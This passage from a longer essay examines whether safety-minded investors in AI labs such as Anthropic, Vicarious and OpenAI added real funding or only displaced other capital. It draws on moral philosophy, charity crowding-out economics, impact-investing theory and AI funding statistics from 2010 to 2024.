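In May 2024, the host of Manifold asked Tallinn whether he visits Anthropic and tells Dario Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he doesn't try, because it wouldn't work. He said he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who do not care. In his 2025 exchange with Ellen, he also described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gives away more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving matters more if AI progresses faster. AI shares should also gain most in that case, so he would have more to give when he expects safety work to need it most.

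He also has a rule for limiting the harm. He told Manifold that his main constraint is not to accelerate the companies, so he is always a small investor. Semafor reported in 2023 that he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. That is an average of roughly $1 million each, which fits the rule. His part in Anthropic fits it less well, since he led the Series A. (A lead investor negotiates the terms and need not supply most of the money.)

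But if someone else would have supplied every dollar, a large investment speeds up a lab no more than a small one does. It would also displace more money from investors who don't care about safety, and earn more for safety work. Staying small makes sense only for an investor who suspects that nobody else would have supplied some of his money. That suspicion is reasonable, but it conflicts with Tallinn's certainty that Anthropic could have raised as much without him. He told Semafor that at the start he liked the idea of Anthropic as a lab focused on safety, but also thought "this is proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up the others.

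### What is left once the money is replaceable

Displacing another investor does little good on its own. A venture fund that loses its place in Anthropic's round can put its cash into a rival lab instead. The benefit has to come from what the new shareholder does with the shares.

Tallinn's own account suggests that his investments gave him little voice. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed the letter. He complained of people who were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. The letter is only one case, and a company may listen to an investor on matters that never become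 public. Tallinn also still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious of the labs. By April 2026, however, he told Manifold that individual stakeholders in Anthropic had less and less voice as its board grew, and that he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do. Formal conditions, such as board seats, may constrain a company more than advice does, but FTX's $500 million bought non-voting shares.

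The returns are a better argument for investing. In the Larkspur example, Ana's $6 million grew to $22.5 million on paper in a year. If an ordinary share fund would have turned the same $6 million into $6.6 million, choosing the lab gave her an extra $15.9 million for safety work. That holds even if she was entirely replaceable, because the profit would otherwise have gone to an investor with other plans for it.

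But she has to be able to sell her shares. Tallinn acknowledged that his policy works badly if advanced AI arrives very soon, because he can't quickly turn shares in private companies into grants. By Ellen's count, grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Tallinn's main channels for giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said about half of his philanthropy did not appear there.

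The money also has to do some good, and Tallinn acknowledges that it is hard to know whether it will. He told Manifold in 2024 that companies almost immediately use advances in safety to make their systems more capable, so a grant meant to reduce the danger may increase it. Wei Dai said he did not regret turning down a stake in Anthropic that would have grown about 350-fold, partly because he found it hard to identify people who he was confident would not do more harm than good with the money. He had often regretted his earlier attempts to fund others. The argument from returns therefore works best for an investor who will certainly give the profits away and has a good record of choosing recipients.

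### Why Wei Dai refused

Dai had other reasons besides not wanting to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. He did not want to take part personally in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour.

None of these reasons depends on whether Anthropic needed his money. If a venture fund had taken his place, the company would have had the same cash, but the fund's investment would have given engineers worried about AI no evidence about whether Anthropic was safe to join.

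One participant in the online discussion suggested that Dai could have invested and said publicly that he did not endorse the company. Another doubted this would work, because companies tend to shut critical shareholders out of later funding rounds, and a shareholder who lobbies for regulation may be acting against his own financial interest. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he has campaigned for limits on AI while holding a large stake in Anthropic. But he was already rich and had worried about AI for more than a decade when he invested, so he may be unusually hard to sway. Ellen proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that its engineers could take them into account and its executives could be asked to respond to them.

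Tallinn agreed that the signal mattered. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it on a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about AI. Still, it was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers debated this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) described a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks his country should not be doing the research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could say the same. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to rebut.

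Glover thought the best answer was to look for consequences that the scientist had overlooked. Taking the job lends it some standing among colleagues who respect him. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Working against his convictions may damage his honesty or self-respect. Dai's worries about approval and bias are similar. Glover added that the scientist might have found more useful work elsewhere. An investor's money also has other uses.

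But these side effects aren't always decisive. Glover imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family to feed and little chance of finding other work, who might do better to take the job. Tallinn's position in 2021 was nearly the opposite. He was well known among people worried about AI and didn't need the money, so the side effects of his choice were unusually large. His reputation might have made Anthropic listen to him, but it also made his approval more valuable to the company.

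Dai's wish not to take part is harder to explain by its effects. Glover discussed a similar idea, which he named after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was sceptical, because other people may suffer when one person refuses to do wrong. In an example he took from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. If the visitor refuses, all twenty die. Glover thought we could admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he had chosen wrongly. Similarly, if Tallinn's returns pay for work that prevents a disaster, refusing them would have kept him uninvolved but might have let the disaster happen. If they don't, Dai gave up only money by not investing.

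Being a small investor is a different excuse from being a replaceable one. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, someone who supplies 1% of the money for a harmful project can't call his share of the harm zero just because it is small. Tallinn's rule reduces his share, but a lab can still raise a large sum from many small investors.

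### Five replaceable investors

Suppose a lab needs exactly $100 million to start, and only five investors are interested, each willing to pay up to $25 million. All five join and pay $20 million each. If any one of them had refused, the other four would have paid $25 million each and the lab would have started on the same day. Each investor can therefore correctly say, "I was replaceable," because their own decision added nothing to the lab's funding. Yet the five together added the full $100 million, since there would be no lab if they had all refused. Even two refusals would have been enough to stop it, because the remaining three investors could have raised only $75 million.

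Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act alone changes nothing. In his example, two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. On this view, if the lab does harm, Marta's replaceability does not excuse her.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the two gunmen act wrongly together, but that neither acts wrongly in the sense of making the outcome worse. Whether to blame either man depends on what he intended and had reason to believe. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because this made the other's shot more likely. Something similar applies to investors who encourage one another to join a round. Ellen wrote that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz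 to invest in Anthropic. Such advice can make a difference even when the adviser's own money would not.

Some readers took Parfit's original argument to mean that merely taking part can make an act wrong. Björn Petersson (2004) argued against this reading in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, on the grounds that the causal connection between the act and the harm still matters. On this view, Marta, whose cheque helped pay for the lab, differs from a friend of the investors who approved of the project but paid nothing.

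On Parfit's later view, Marta should refuse if she would lose nothing by it and there is any chance that enough others will refuse too, since refusing can't make things worse and might prevent the harm. But Parfit noted that people who act alone often do give something up. An investor like Tallinn would give up the good he could have done with his influence and his returns.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other four has an independent 5% chance of refusing. Marta's refusal stops the lab only if exactly one of them also refuses, which has a probability of about 17%. If she is willing to invest, the lab starts unless two or more of the others refuse, so she has about a 99% chance of becoming a shareholder and doing some good. She should therefore refuse if the lab's harm would be more than about six times the good she could do as a shareholder. Replaceability would be a much better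 excuse if there were enough spare money for each investor to pay the whole $100 million alone, because her refusal would then matter only if all four others refused, a chance of 1 in 160,000.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

The calculation assumes that Marta can infer nothing about the others' choices from her own. Tallinn questioned that assumption when he told Ellen that the criticism of his investing was fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory. He used the term loosely to mean choosing a policy for everyone who reasons as you do, instead of a single act for yourself. Two people who work through the same problem in the same way will reach the same answer, even if they never speak. If all five investors think alike, Marta is in effect choosing between five investments and five refusals, and she can no longer justify investing by saying that the other four would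 have invested anyway.

Tallinn saw Dai's refusal as an example of this reasoning. Dai, who had devised a forerunner of the theory, said it was not. He was too unsure how to apply such theories to people, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that one's choices are linked to those of very few others, basically copies of oneself in other possible universes, because people differ in their appetite for risk, ethics and intuitions about AI. Another participant argued that people who refuse because of the theory can influence others in this way only if those others also believe in it.

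Tallinn's and Moskovitz's decisions support Dai. Both men feared AI, worried about signalling approval and had the chance to invest in the same round, but they chose differently. Tallinn said his policy was correlated with Moskovitz's, but that doesn't mean Moskovitz would have refused if Tallinn had.

Investors can also influence each other by talking. Glover described spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same, as when people abandon a falling currency. If Marta announces her refusal, the next investor is no longer replaceable, because one more refusal will stop the lab. Ellen thought the people worried about AI should have coordinated in 2021 to avoid helping another such company start. But a pact among them could have stopped Anthropic only if venture firms would not have provided the money instead.

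## How economists measure whether money adds or displaces

Economists have long studied whether one funder's money replaces another's, mostly by looking at charities. They compare what an organisation raises with what it would have raised without a given contribution:

*additionality = (total raised with the contribution − total raised without it) ÷ contribution*

Crowding out is one minus additionality. Suppose a research institute would otherwise raise $20 million this year, and a new donor gives it $10 million. The institute's total depends on how the other donors respond.

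| Other donors give | Institute's total | Additionality | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $20 million | 0 | 100% (full) |
| $16 million | $26 million | 0.6 | 40% (partial) |
| $20 million | $30 million | 1 | 0% |
| $25 million | $35 million | 1.5 | −50% |

In the last row the gift draws in another $5 million, which economists call crowding in.

The answer also depends on the period measured. If the other donors hold back $10 million this year and give it next year instead, additionality is zero when measured over one year and one when measured over two years. Whether the lab survives can matter far more. In the Larkspur example, Ana's $6 million had an additionality of one third if the lab could have survived until another offer came. If the lab would otherwise have closed, the $30 million that a venture fund invested a year later also depended on her, and her additionality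 is six ($36 million divided by $6 million). That $30 million depended on the venture fund too, so Ana doesn't get all the credit or all the blame for the total.

### When a charity wins a grant

In the classic model, which Peter Warr and other economists worked out in the 1980s, donors care only about how much a charity has to spend, not who gave it. Suppose Nadia plans to give her local food bank $300, but the government taxes her $100 and gives it to the food bank. She cuts her gift to $200, so the food bank still gets $300 and crowding out is complete.

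But the crowding out is complete only because Nadia paid for the grant. If a stranger gives the $100 instead, Nadia is in effect $100 richer, and she may cut her own donation by less than $100. Open Philanthropy was closer to the stranger when it funded OpenAI, so even this model predicts slightly less than full crowding out.

The economist James Andreoni added that people also enjoy giving, a feeling he called "warm glow". Somebody else's $100 doesn't provide that feeling, so donors who have it cut their own giving by less. His NBER review, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, also describes how a grant can attract donations. If a new building costs more than any one donor can pay, each may give nothing because they expect the others to give nothing. Fundraisers therefore tend to collect about 30% of the goal from a few large donors before they announce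 the campaign. An early grant can reassure donors in the same way.

The best-known American estimates are closer to full crowding out than to none. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied the tax returns of 8,062 charities from 1985 to 2002. Events such as hurricanes can raise both government grants and private gifts, which can make grants look as if they attract gifts, so they used statistical methods to separate the effect of the grants from that of such events. They found that a $1,000 grant reduced private giving by $727, an additionality of about 0.27.

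Giving fell because the charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in gifts. With fundraising held constant, donors gave $45 more. Many managers set a target for the year and stop fundraising once they reach it, even if another dollar spent on it would bring in several more. Andreoni and Payne also studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities and estimated crowding out at close to 100%, again mostly because of reduced fundraising.

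These charities ran shelters, food banks and similar services. An AI lab whose computing bill rises every year has no obvious point at which to stop raising money, so the North American figures probably overstate how much other funding a grant to such a lab would displace.

British lottery grants had a very different effect. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) compared how the incomes of winning and losing charities changed, using 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme between 2002 and 2005. The committees did not award grants strictly by score, so the economists could also compare winners and losers with similar scores.

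Among charities with yearly incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by about £1 over five years. Among those with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, each pound raised total income by 93p over three years and £1.64 over five. The £1.64 estimate is shaky because it differs from £1 only at the 10% significance level, and it falls to £1.11 when the comparison covers only charities whose applications the same committee could plausibly have approved or rejected. There was no clear effect for charities with incomes above £1 million, but the grants were small relative to those incomes, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

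After adjusting for other differences, Andreoni and colleagues also estimated that winning a grant cut the rate at which charities disappeared from the records by about 27%. They suggest that the grants displaced so little because most paid for new, separate projects for which the charities might not have sought other money. Small charities also had few other sources for such sums, since their median grant was more than twice their yearly income. A newly founded lab is in a similar position, although its founders may know far richer people.

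The most recent evidence comes from Walsh (2025), *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, which studied much larger gifts: 567 donations that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott made between 2020 and 2022. They averaged $8.4 million, roughly a year's revenue for the recipient, and came without warning or restrictions. Walsh matched each recipient with four nonprofits of similar size and growth. Within two years, the recipients had attracted further contributions worth 64% of the average gift, which implies an additionality of 1.64.

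Scott chose organisations with stable finances and experienced leaders, so other donors may have been about to notice them anyway. Matching on past growth reduces this problem but can't remove it. The figure also doesn't show where the extra money would otherwise have gone. If a donor follows Scott to one food bank and gives less to another, the first food bank gains more than food banks do overall. Likewise, an investor's money could have high additionality for one AI lab but add much less to the total that AI labs raise.

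### Why the estimates disagree

*Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review that pools earlier studies, found that estimates of how government support affects donations depend heavily on the method. An extra dollar of support was associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in other data. One likely reason is that experimenters tell their subjects about the support, whereas real donors may not learn of it until long after they have given.

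Donors who hear about a grant may infer that somebody has checked the charity. This explanation fits the results of Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, which found strong evidence in American tax returns that government grants attract private gifts. It also fits the British data, in which lottery grants had a somewhat larger effect for charities less than ten years old, which donors knew less about.

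Well-informed people learn much less from a grant. Andreoni and Payne's Canadian work contains some evidence that government grants reduce the money a charity gets from other foundations, which probably know its quality already. If so, Open Philanthropy's approval would have influenced a stranger to AI more than the technologists who were already funding OpenAI. Gannaway, Heutel and Price's *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education* found that National Science Foundation grants to one large public university increased the number of donations but reduced their average size.

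A funder can raise a charity's income without giving it money. Hungerman, Harrison and Li (2026), in *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?*, studied a $100 million competition whose sponsor later offered publicity, introductions and advice to some of the charities that lost. They estimate that this help brought in over $40 million in the following years and made a substantial difference to the smaller charities. The additionality formula doesn't work here because it divides by the funder's monetary contribution, which is zero.

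### Why shares behave differently

A charity can accept every gift, but a company that sells new shares dilutes its existing owners, so founders usually limit how much they sell. If a funding round is full and other investors are waiting to get in, each dollar accepted displaces one of theirs and crowding out is complete, though it may be zero if nobody is waiting.

Investors also have different motives from donors. A donor who cares only about a charity's total funding can give less when someone else gives. An investor who wants a profit doesn't have that reason to invest less, because another person's cash lets the company operate longer and makes the investor's own shares safer. We therefore can't use the charity estimates to work out how much venture capital Tallinn's purchase displaced.

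An investor who raises the share price adds some money to a round even if other investors would have bought all the shares. Suppose a company could sell 10 million shares at $4.50 each. A mission-driven investor's bid raises the price to $5, and she buys 4 million shares for $20 million. The company raises $50 million instead of $45 million, so her additionality is $5 million, or 25% of her investment. Her other $15 million replaces money from other investors. A buyer in a secondary sale helps the company only indirectly, for instance if a higher share price makes its next round easier.

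### A good company and a useful investor

People who invest to do good as well as earn a return often cite the good done by the companies they own. In *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2013), Paul Brest and Kelly Born distinguish a company's effects from its investors' effects. A company that makes mosquito nets has "enterprise impact" if fewer people catch malaria because of it. Its investor has "investment impact" only if the company makes more nets, or better ones, than it would have without the investment. Someone who invests in a clean-technology fund that ordinary investors would have filled anyway has no investment impact, however good the technology is. The same test applies to investors in a company that does harm.

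Brest and Born thought investment impact is easiest to establish when an investor accepts terms that ordinary investors wouldn't, such as a lower return or more risk for the same return. An investor who expects a full market return has to explain why nobody else took the opportunity. They thought there was no good explanation in the market for large listed companies. In smaller private markets, other investors may not know about the company, may wrongly doubt that it can make money, or may follow rules that exclude it, such as a limit on how long they can wait for a return.

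An AI research lab plausibly faced some of these obstacles in 2021. If venture firms were as puzzled by GPT-3 as Midha recalls, Tallinn had what Brest and Born call perspicacity, the ability to see an opportunity that others miss. But if venture firms would have offered a better valuation, as Tallinn suggested, they had seen the opportunity too, and he got a bargain. Both accounts are possible, but only the first implies high additionality.

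Whether the first investors made a sacrifice depends on the return they could reasonably expect when they invested, not on their later gains. A stake that grew 350-fold may still have been a poor bet at the time. Brest and Born also warned that an investment that looks like an ordinary commercial one may contain a hidden sacrifice, such as unusual risk or weeks of unpaid research. They questioned how much of the impact-investing market combined market returns with impact, and a later essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review called the combination difficult but not impossible.

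### When socially minded capital changes what gets funded

Much of the theory concerns listed shares. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) asked what happens when socially conscious investors sell the shares of companies they consider harmful. Other people have to buy those shares, so the price must fall a little. This raises the company's cost of capital (the return it has to offer investors), so some of its projects are no longer worth starting. How far the cost rises depends on how much money the socially conscious investors control, what share of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' returns move with those of other companies.

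In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The shares they avoid move almost in step with the rest, so other investors need little extra return to hold more of them. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that this raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $4,400 a year for a company with $100 million of capital. They estimated that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found little effect on share prices when companies entered or left a large social index.

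Their result assumes that buyers have close substitutes. This is reasonable for a broad portfolio of listed companies, but less so for a start-up with a handful of possible backers, where one refusal may remove a large part of the available money. Even for listed companies, Favilukis, Garlappi and Uppal argue that small differences in the cost of capital can mislead people about how well investment restrictions work, because the models behind them take the economy's output as given instead of letting companies decide how much to invest. By contrast, *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) cites Berk and van Binsbergen's work as a reason to doubt that investors can help cleaner companies grow by making their capital cheaper.

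According to Berk and van Binsbergen, whether new money adds funding or displaces other investors' money depends on whether the project is profitable. If a project's expected earnings, discounted for time and risk, exceed its cost, plenty of investors will fund it, and refusing to join them changes little. If the earnings fall short, the project will happen only if somebody accepts a loss for the sake of its social value. By this test, the effect of the EA-linked investors' money depends on whether Anthropic looked profitable to ordinary investors in 2021. However, the test assumes that investors can recognise a profitable project, and the obstacles Brest and Born describe sometimes prevent them from doing so.

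*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models what happens when investors compete to own socially valuable companies. Suppose one company makes cheap vaccines at a healthy profit, while another makes equally useful vaccines but falls slightly short of the returns commercial investors require. Investors who want to own good companies bid for the first, but it already had plenty of backers, so they pay a high price and mostly displace other investors. The second is a better choice for an investor who cares about how many people get vaccinated, because the money changes more there and there is less competition for the shares. Green and Roth found that less common strategies can produce both more impact and higher returns.

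They also found that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. In the example, the second vaccine maker could cut its costs until commercial investors wanted to fund it, then grow with their money. The argument assumes that commercial investors follow profit and social investors compete over the same companies. It is least useful for a lab whose profits nobody can estimate.

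*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) shows that a fund can change a company's behaviour even when profit-seeking investors will supply unlimited money at the market rate. Suppose a company can build a dirty factory that earns $3 million and does $5 million of harm, or a clean one that earns $2 million and does none. Profit-seeking investors prefer the dirty one. A fund that only refuses to own harmful companies doesn't change that choice. But a fund that considers what would happen without its money can see that giving up $1 million would prevent $5 million of harm. It can offer the company cheaper financing on condition that it builds the clean factory.

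The result requires a fund that may sacrifice some return and that counts the harm it prevents, not just the harm done by the companies it owns. When such capital is scarce, the fund should rank companies by how much social good its money can achieve in each. Oehmke and Opp find that when companies can't raise all the money they want, responsible capital is best used to expand clean production beyond what ordinary investors would finance. The two kinds of money then complement each other, and society does better with both.

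This model partly supports the claim that money for AI labs was replaceable and still made the labs safer, but only if the investor gives something up in exchange for safer conduct. An investor who takes the best available return from a lab that others would gladly fund, and asks for nothing else, changes neither the lab's budget nor its behaviour.

### What this predicts for a research lab

Additionality should be high for a lab with two months of cash, no product and a plan that few investors understand. It should be higher still if the lab needs a minimum sum to do anything useful, such as the cost of one large training run, because a large first investment then makes it safer for others to invest. A respected backer with no personal ties to the founders should attract the most additional money, since outsiders may assume that friends invested out of friendship.

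Two years later the same lab may have a working model, paying customers and more investors than it has shares to sell. A new investor then adds very little, even with a large sum, unless she pays more than the others would or accepts conditions they would reject. If the lab had decided to raise $500 million and three other funds were each ready to provide all of it, her $500 million would have an additionality of zero. If the other funds could find only $200 million between them, her investment would add at least $300 million.

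How much a grant to a non-profit lab adds depends more on what the lab does next. If the lab treats the money as part of a fixed budget and stops looking for donors, the American charity figures suggest that most of the grant may add nothing. If it spends the money on a project it would otherwise have dropped and keeps fundraising, the British lottery grants are the better guide. A donor can influence the lab's choice by asking it to keep fundraising, or by paying in stages as other money arrives.

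## How much capital AI companies could draw on, 2010 to 2024

In 2010, the year DeepMind started, AI start-ups worldwide raised $45 million, according to CB Insights (2016), a firm that tracks private companies. It counted only start-ups whose main business was developing AI. They raised $394 million in 2014 and $310 million in 2015. Anthropic's later Series A raised $124 million, equal to 40% of the 2015 total.

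Most deals were small. Half of those in 2015 were seed rounds, and another 19% were Series A. The 60 deals in 2014 averaged $6.6 million, or $4.9 million without the $103.5 million raised by one company, Sentient Technologies.

The best-funded companies were also building things to sell. Sentient, which came first on CB Insights' list with $144 million in all, had recently launched an automated sales assistant for an online shoe shop. Others in the top ten were working on digital assistants or machine-learning tools. (DeepMind isn't on the list. It may have raised less than the $30 million of the company in tenth place, or CB Insights may have left it out because Google already owned it.)

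Unlike the two companies ranked above it, Vicarious, which was third with $67 million, was a research lab that hoped to build general intelligence, meaning software able to learn whatever a person can. Its history is the closest thing to a test of whether ordinary investors would fund such a lab in the early 2010s.

### Vicarious, a lab without a product

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010. In August 2012 it raised a $15 million Series A, the largest early-stage round CB Insights counted that year. Good Ventures led the round. According to its announcement (Good Ventures, 2012), the investor was a for-profit firm founded by Dustin Moskovitz that would donate all its earnings to the foundation of the same name. Moskovitz joined the lab's board. Cari Tuna, then his fiancée, said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world".

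More than four years before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the couple's money bought a board seat at a lab aiming at general intelligence, and for a similar reason. The deal is therefore relevant here, though it isn't one of the four at the centre of the dispute. They took on a good deal of risk, since George said in Xconomy's *Vicarious Receives $15,000,000 Series A Round* that commercial products were still several years off.

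Peter Thiel's Founders Fund also invested in the Series A, and might have led it if Moskovitz had declined. It had led an earlier round in which Moskovitz also took part, as The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012) reported. Phoenix had worked at Founders Fund as an entrepreneur in residence, so the firm knew him well, much as Anthropic's first investors later knew its founders.

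In March 2014 Vicarious raised another $40 million. This time a conventional venture firm, Formation 8, led the round, and Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher joined it, according to VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014). Vicarious (2020) later listed the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Thiel among the investors. The lab still had no product. It had demonstrated software that could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and its AI was still learning to recognise objects. It planned to reproduce the brain's neocortex in computer code, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014).

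This is good evidence for the replacement argument. Nineteen months after an EA-linked investor led the Series A, a venture firm led a round nearly three times as large, based on a demonstration and an ambition. But by then Vicarious had already spent 19 months working with Moskovitz's money, so the new investors' interest in 2014 doesn't show that they would have invested in 2012, when it had less to show them. Several were also very rich individuals, who can back a project because it excites them, whereas venture fund partners have to answer to the people whose money they invest.

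Vicarious became a robotics company rather than a frontier lab. In November 2014 ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots, invested $12 million by itself because it wanted help with machine learning and with robots that work alongside people (Robohub's *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious*, 2014). Vicarious had already become a robotics company by the time Khosla took part in a later $50 million round, according to Vicarious' *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020). When Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the business in 2022, Vicarious had raised $250 million and was installing robot systems for customers (ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*). George and a small team went to DeepMind. Jack Clark (2022), in his AI newsletter *Import AI 293*, called Vicarious a lab that had spent most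 of a decade trying to build superintelligence.

Vicarious raised nearly three quarters of its $250 million after 2014, while it was turning towards robots. Investors may have been more willing to pay for robots than for a theory of the brain, or the research may have stalled and left the founders needing a business. Either way, Vicarious found enough money to survive for about twelve years but became a different kind of company from the one Moskovitz had backed. This suggests that a lab with other investors might not have developed in much the same way.

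### Companies that wanted the researchers

Large technology companies had far more to spend than venture funds did, and in these years they spent much of it on people. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that could recognise common objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese internet company Baidu then offered the three $12 million to join it. They declined, but the offer made them wonder what they were worth, so they put themselves up for auction.

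Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for DNNresearch, the company owned by Hinton and his students. DeepMind, the only start-up among the bidders, soon dropped out. Microsoft left after the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and then left for good. Google and Baidu were still raising their bids when Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) made the sale public in March 2013. The price came to almost $15 million per person and was nearly as much as all the AI start-ups in CB Insights' count had raised in 2010.

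The same companies were building their own laboratories. Google already had a deep-learning team, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng had founded and led. Facebook set up a group in September 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, to run it, as MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) reported. According to Meta, Zuckerberg went to an academic conference himself to recruit. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu hired Ng in May 2014 to run its three research labs, and planned to spend $300 million over five years on a lab and a development office in Silicon Valley. That is an average of $60 million a year for one site, about a fifth of what all the AI start-ups in CB Insights' count raised in 2015.

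These companies were competing for very few people. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal estimated in January 2014 that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. Besides money, big companies could offer these experts the means to run larger models. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

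By the end of 2012, Big Tech would pay for AI research that had no product. This is strong evidence that such research would have gone ahead without EA-linked money. It is weaker evidence that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have existed as separate companies, because Google and Baidu were bidding for employees. If DeepMind's founders had failed to find backers in 2010, a technology company might have hired them two or three years later, and they would have worked on that company's plans under its managers. The auction also came two years after 2010, when, according to Metz and colleagues, few people were interested in AI.

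Corporations also bought shares in young AI companies. In 2014, 21 deals with at least one corporate investor raised $230 million, according to CB Insights. That is more than half of the year's total, but it includes other investors' money in those rounds, and almost half of the $230 million came from Sentient's round. Most corporate deals between 2010 and 2015 were at an early stage, so a lab that wanted to stay independent could at least have sought corporate investment. Samsung's venture arm, for example, invested in Vicarious in 2015.

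### From millions to hundreds of billions

People who argue that AI never lacked money usually quote much larger numbers, many of them from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists the following totals for worldwide corporate investment in AI.

| Year | All corporate investment | Private investment only |
|---|---|---|
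| 2013 | $14.6 billion | Not shown separately |
| 2015 | $25.4 billion | Not shown separately |
| 2019 | $103 billion | $58 billion |
| 2021 | $361 billion | $145 billion |
| 2022 | $253 billion | $113 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | $104 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $151 billion |

The total for 2015 is about eighty times CB Insights' figure for the same year. Both can be right, because they measure different things.

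The definition of an AI company accounts for a roughly tenfold difference between funding estimates. CB Insights (2016) also published a broader count, which included businesses that apply AI to fields such as medicine, advertising and finance. One of them, the online lender Avant, raised $325 million in a single round in 2015, more than the entire narrow total. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* cites a later update of the broad count, which reached about $5 billion in 2016, up about 60% from the year before. That implies about $3.1 billion for 2015.

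The remaining factor of eight comes from a different database and the kinds of deal it includes. Stanford HAI counts private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Much of this money never reaches a research budget. The buyer in an acquisition pays the old shareholders, as in a secondary sale. In 2021 acquisitions came to $175 billion, more than private investment. A new owner may spend more on a lab after buying it, but the purchase price is not money that the lab's founders could have raised.

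The totals also exclude public money and what listed companies such as Google spend on their own research and data centres, because they cover only deals in privately held companies, as Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) explains. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives a sense of how large the spending outside such totals can be, citing an experimental estimate that AI-related investment inside the European Union may have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the world's venture capital for AI that year. So the AI Index overstates what start-ups could raise and understates what Big Tech could afford.

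Even within a single category, estimates for the same year change from one report to the next. According to Quartz, the 2023 edition of the AI Index put corporate investment in 2021 at $276 billion, whereas the 2026 edition puts it at $361 billion. VentureBeat's *VCs invested over $75B in AI startups in 2020* (2021) reported an OECD count of $3 billion in AI venture capital for 2012, but the OECD now counts $8.3 billion. The OECD's venture capital figure for 2021, $257 billion, is far higher than Stanford HAI's figure for private investment, though venture capital is supposed to be only one part of private investment. These estimates are too uncertain to support an argument that needs any one of them to be accurate to within a third.

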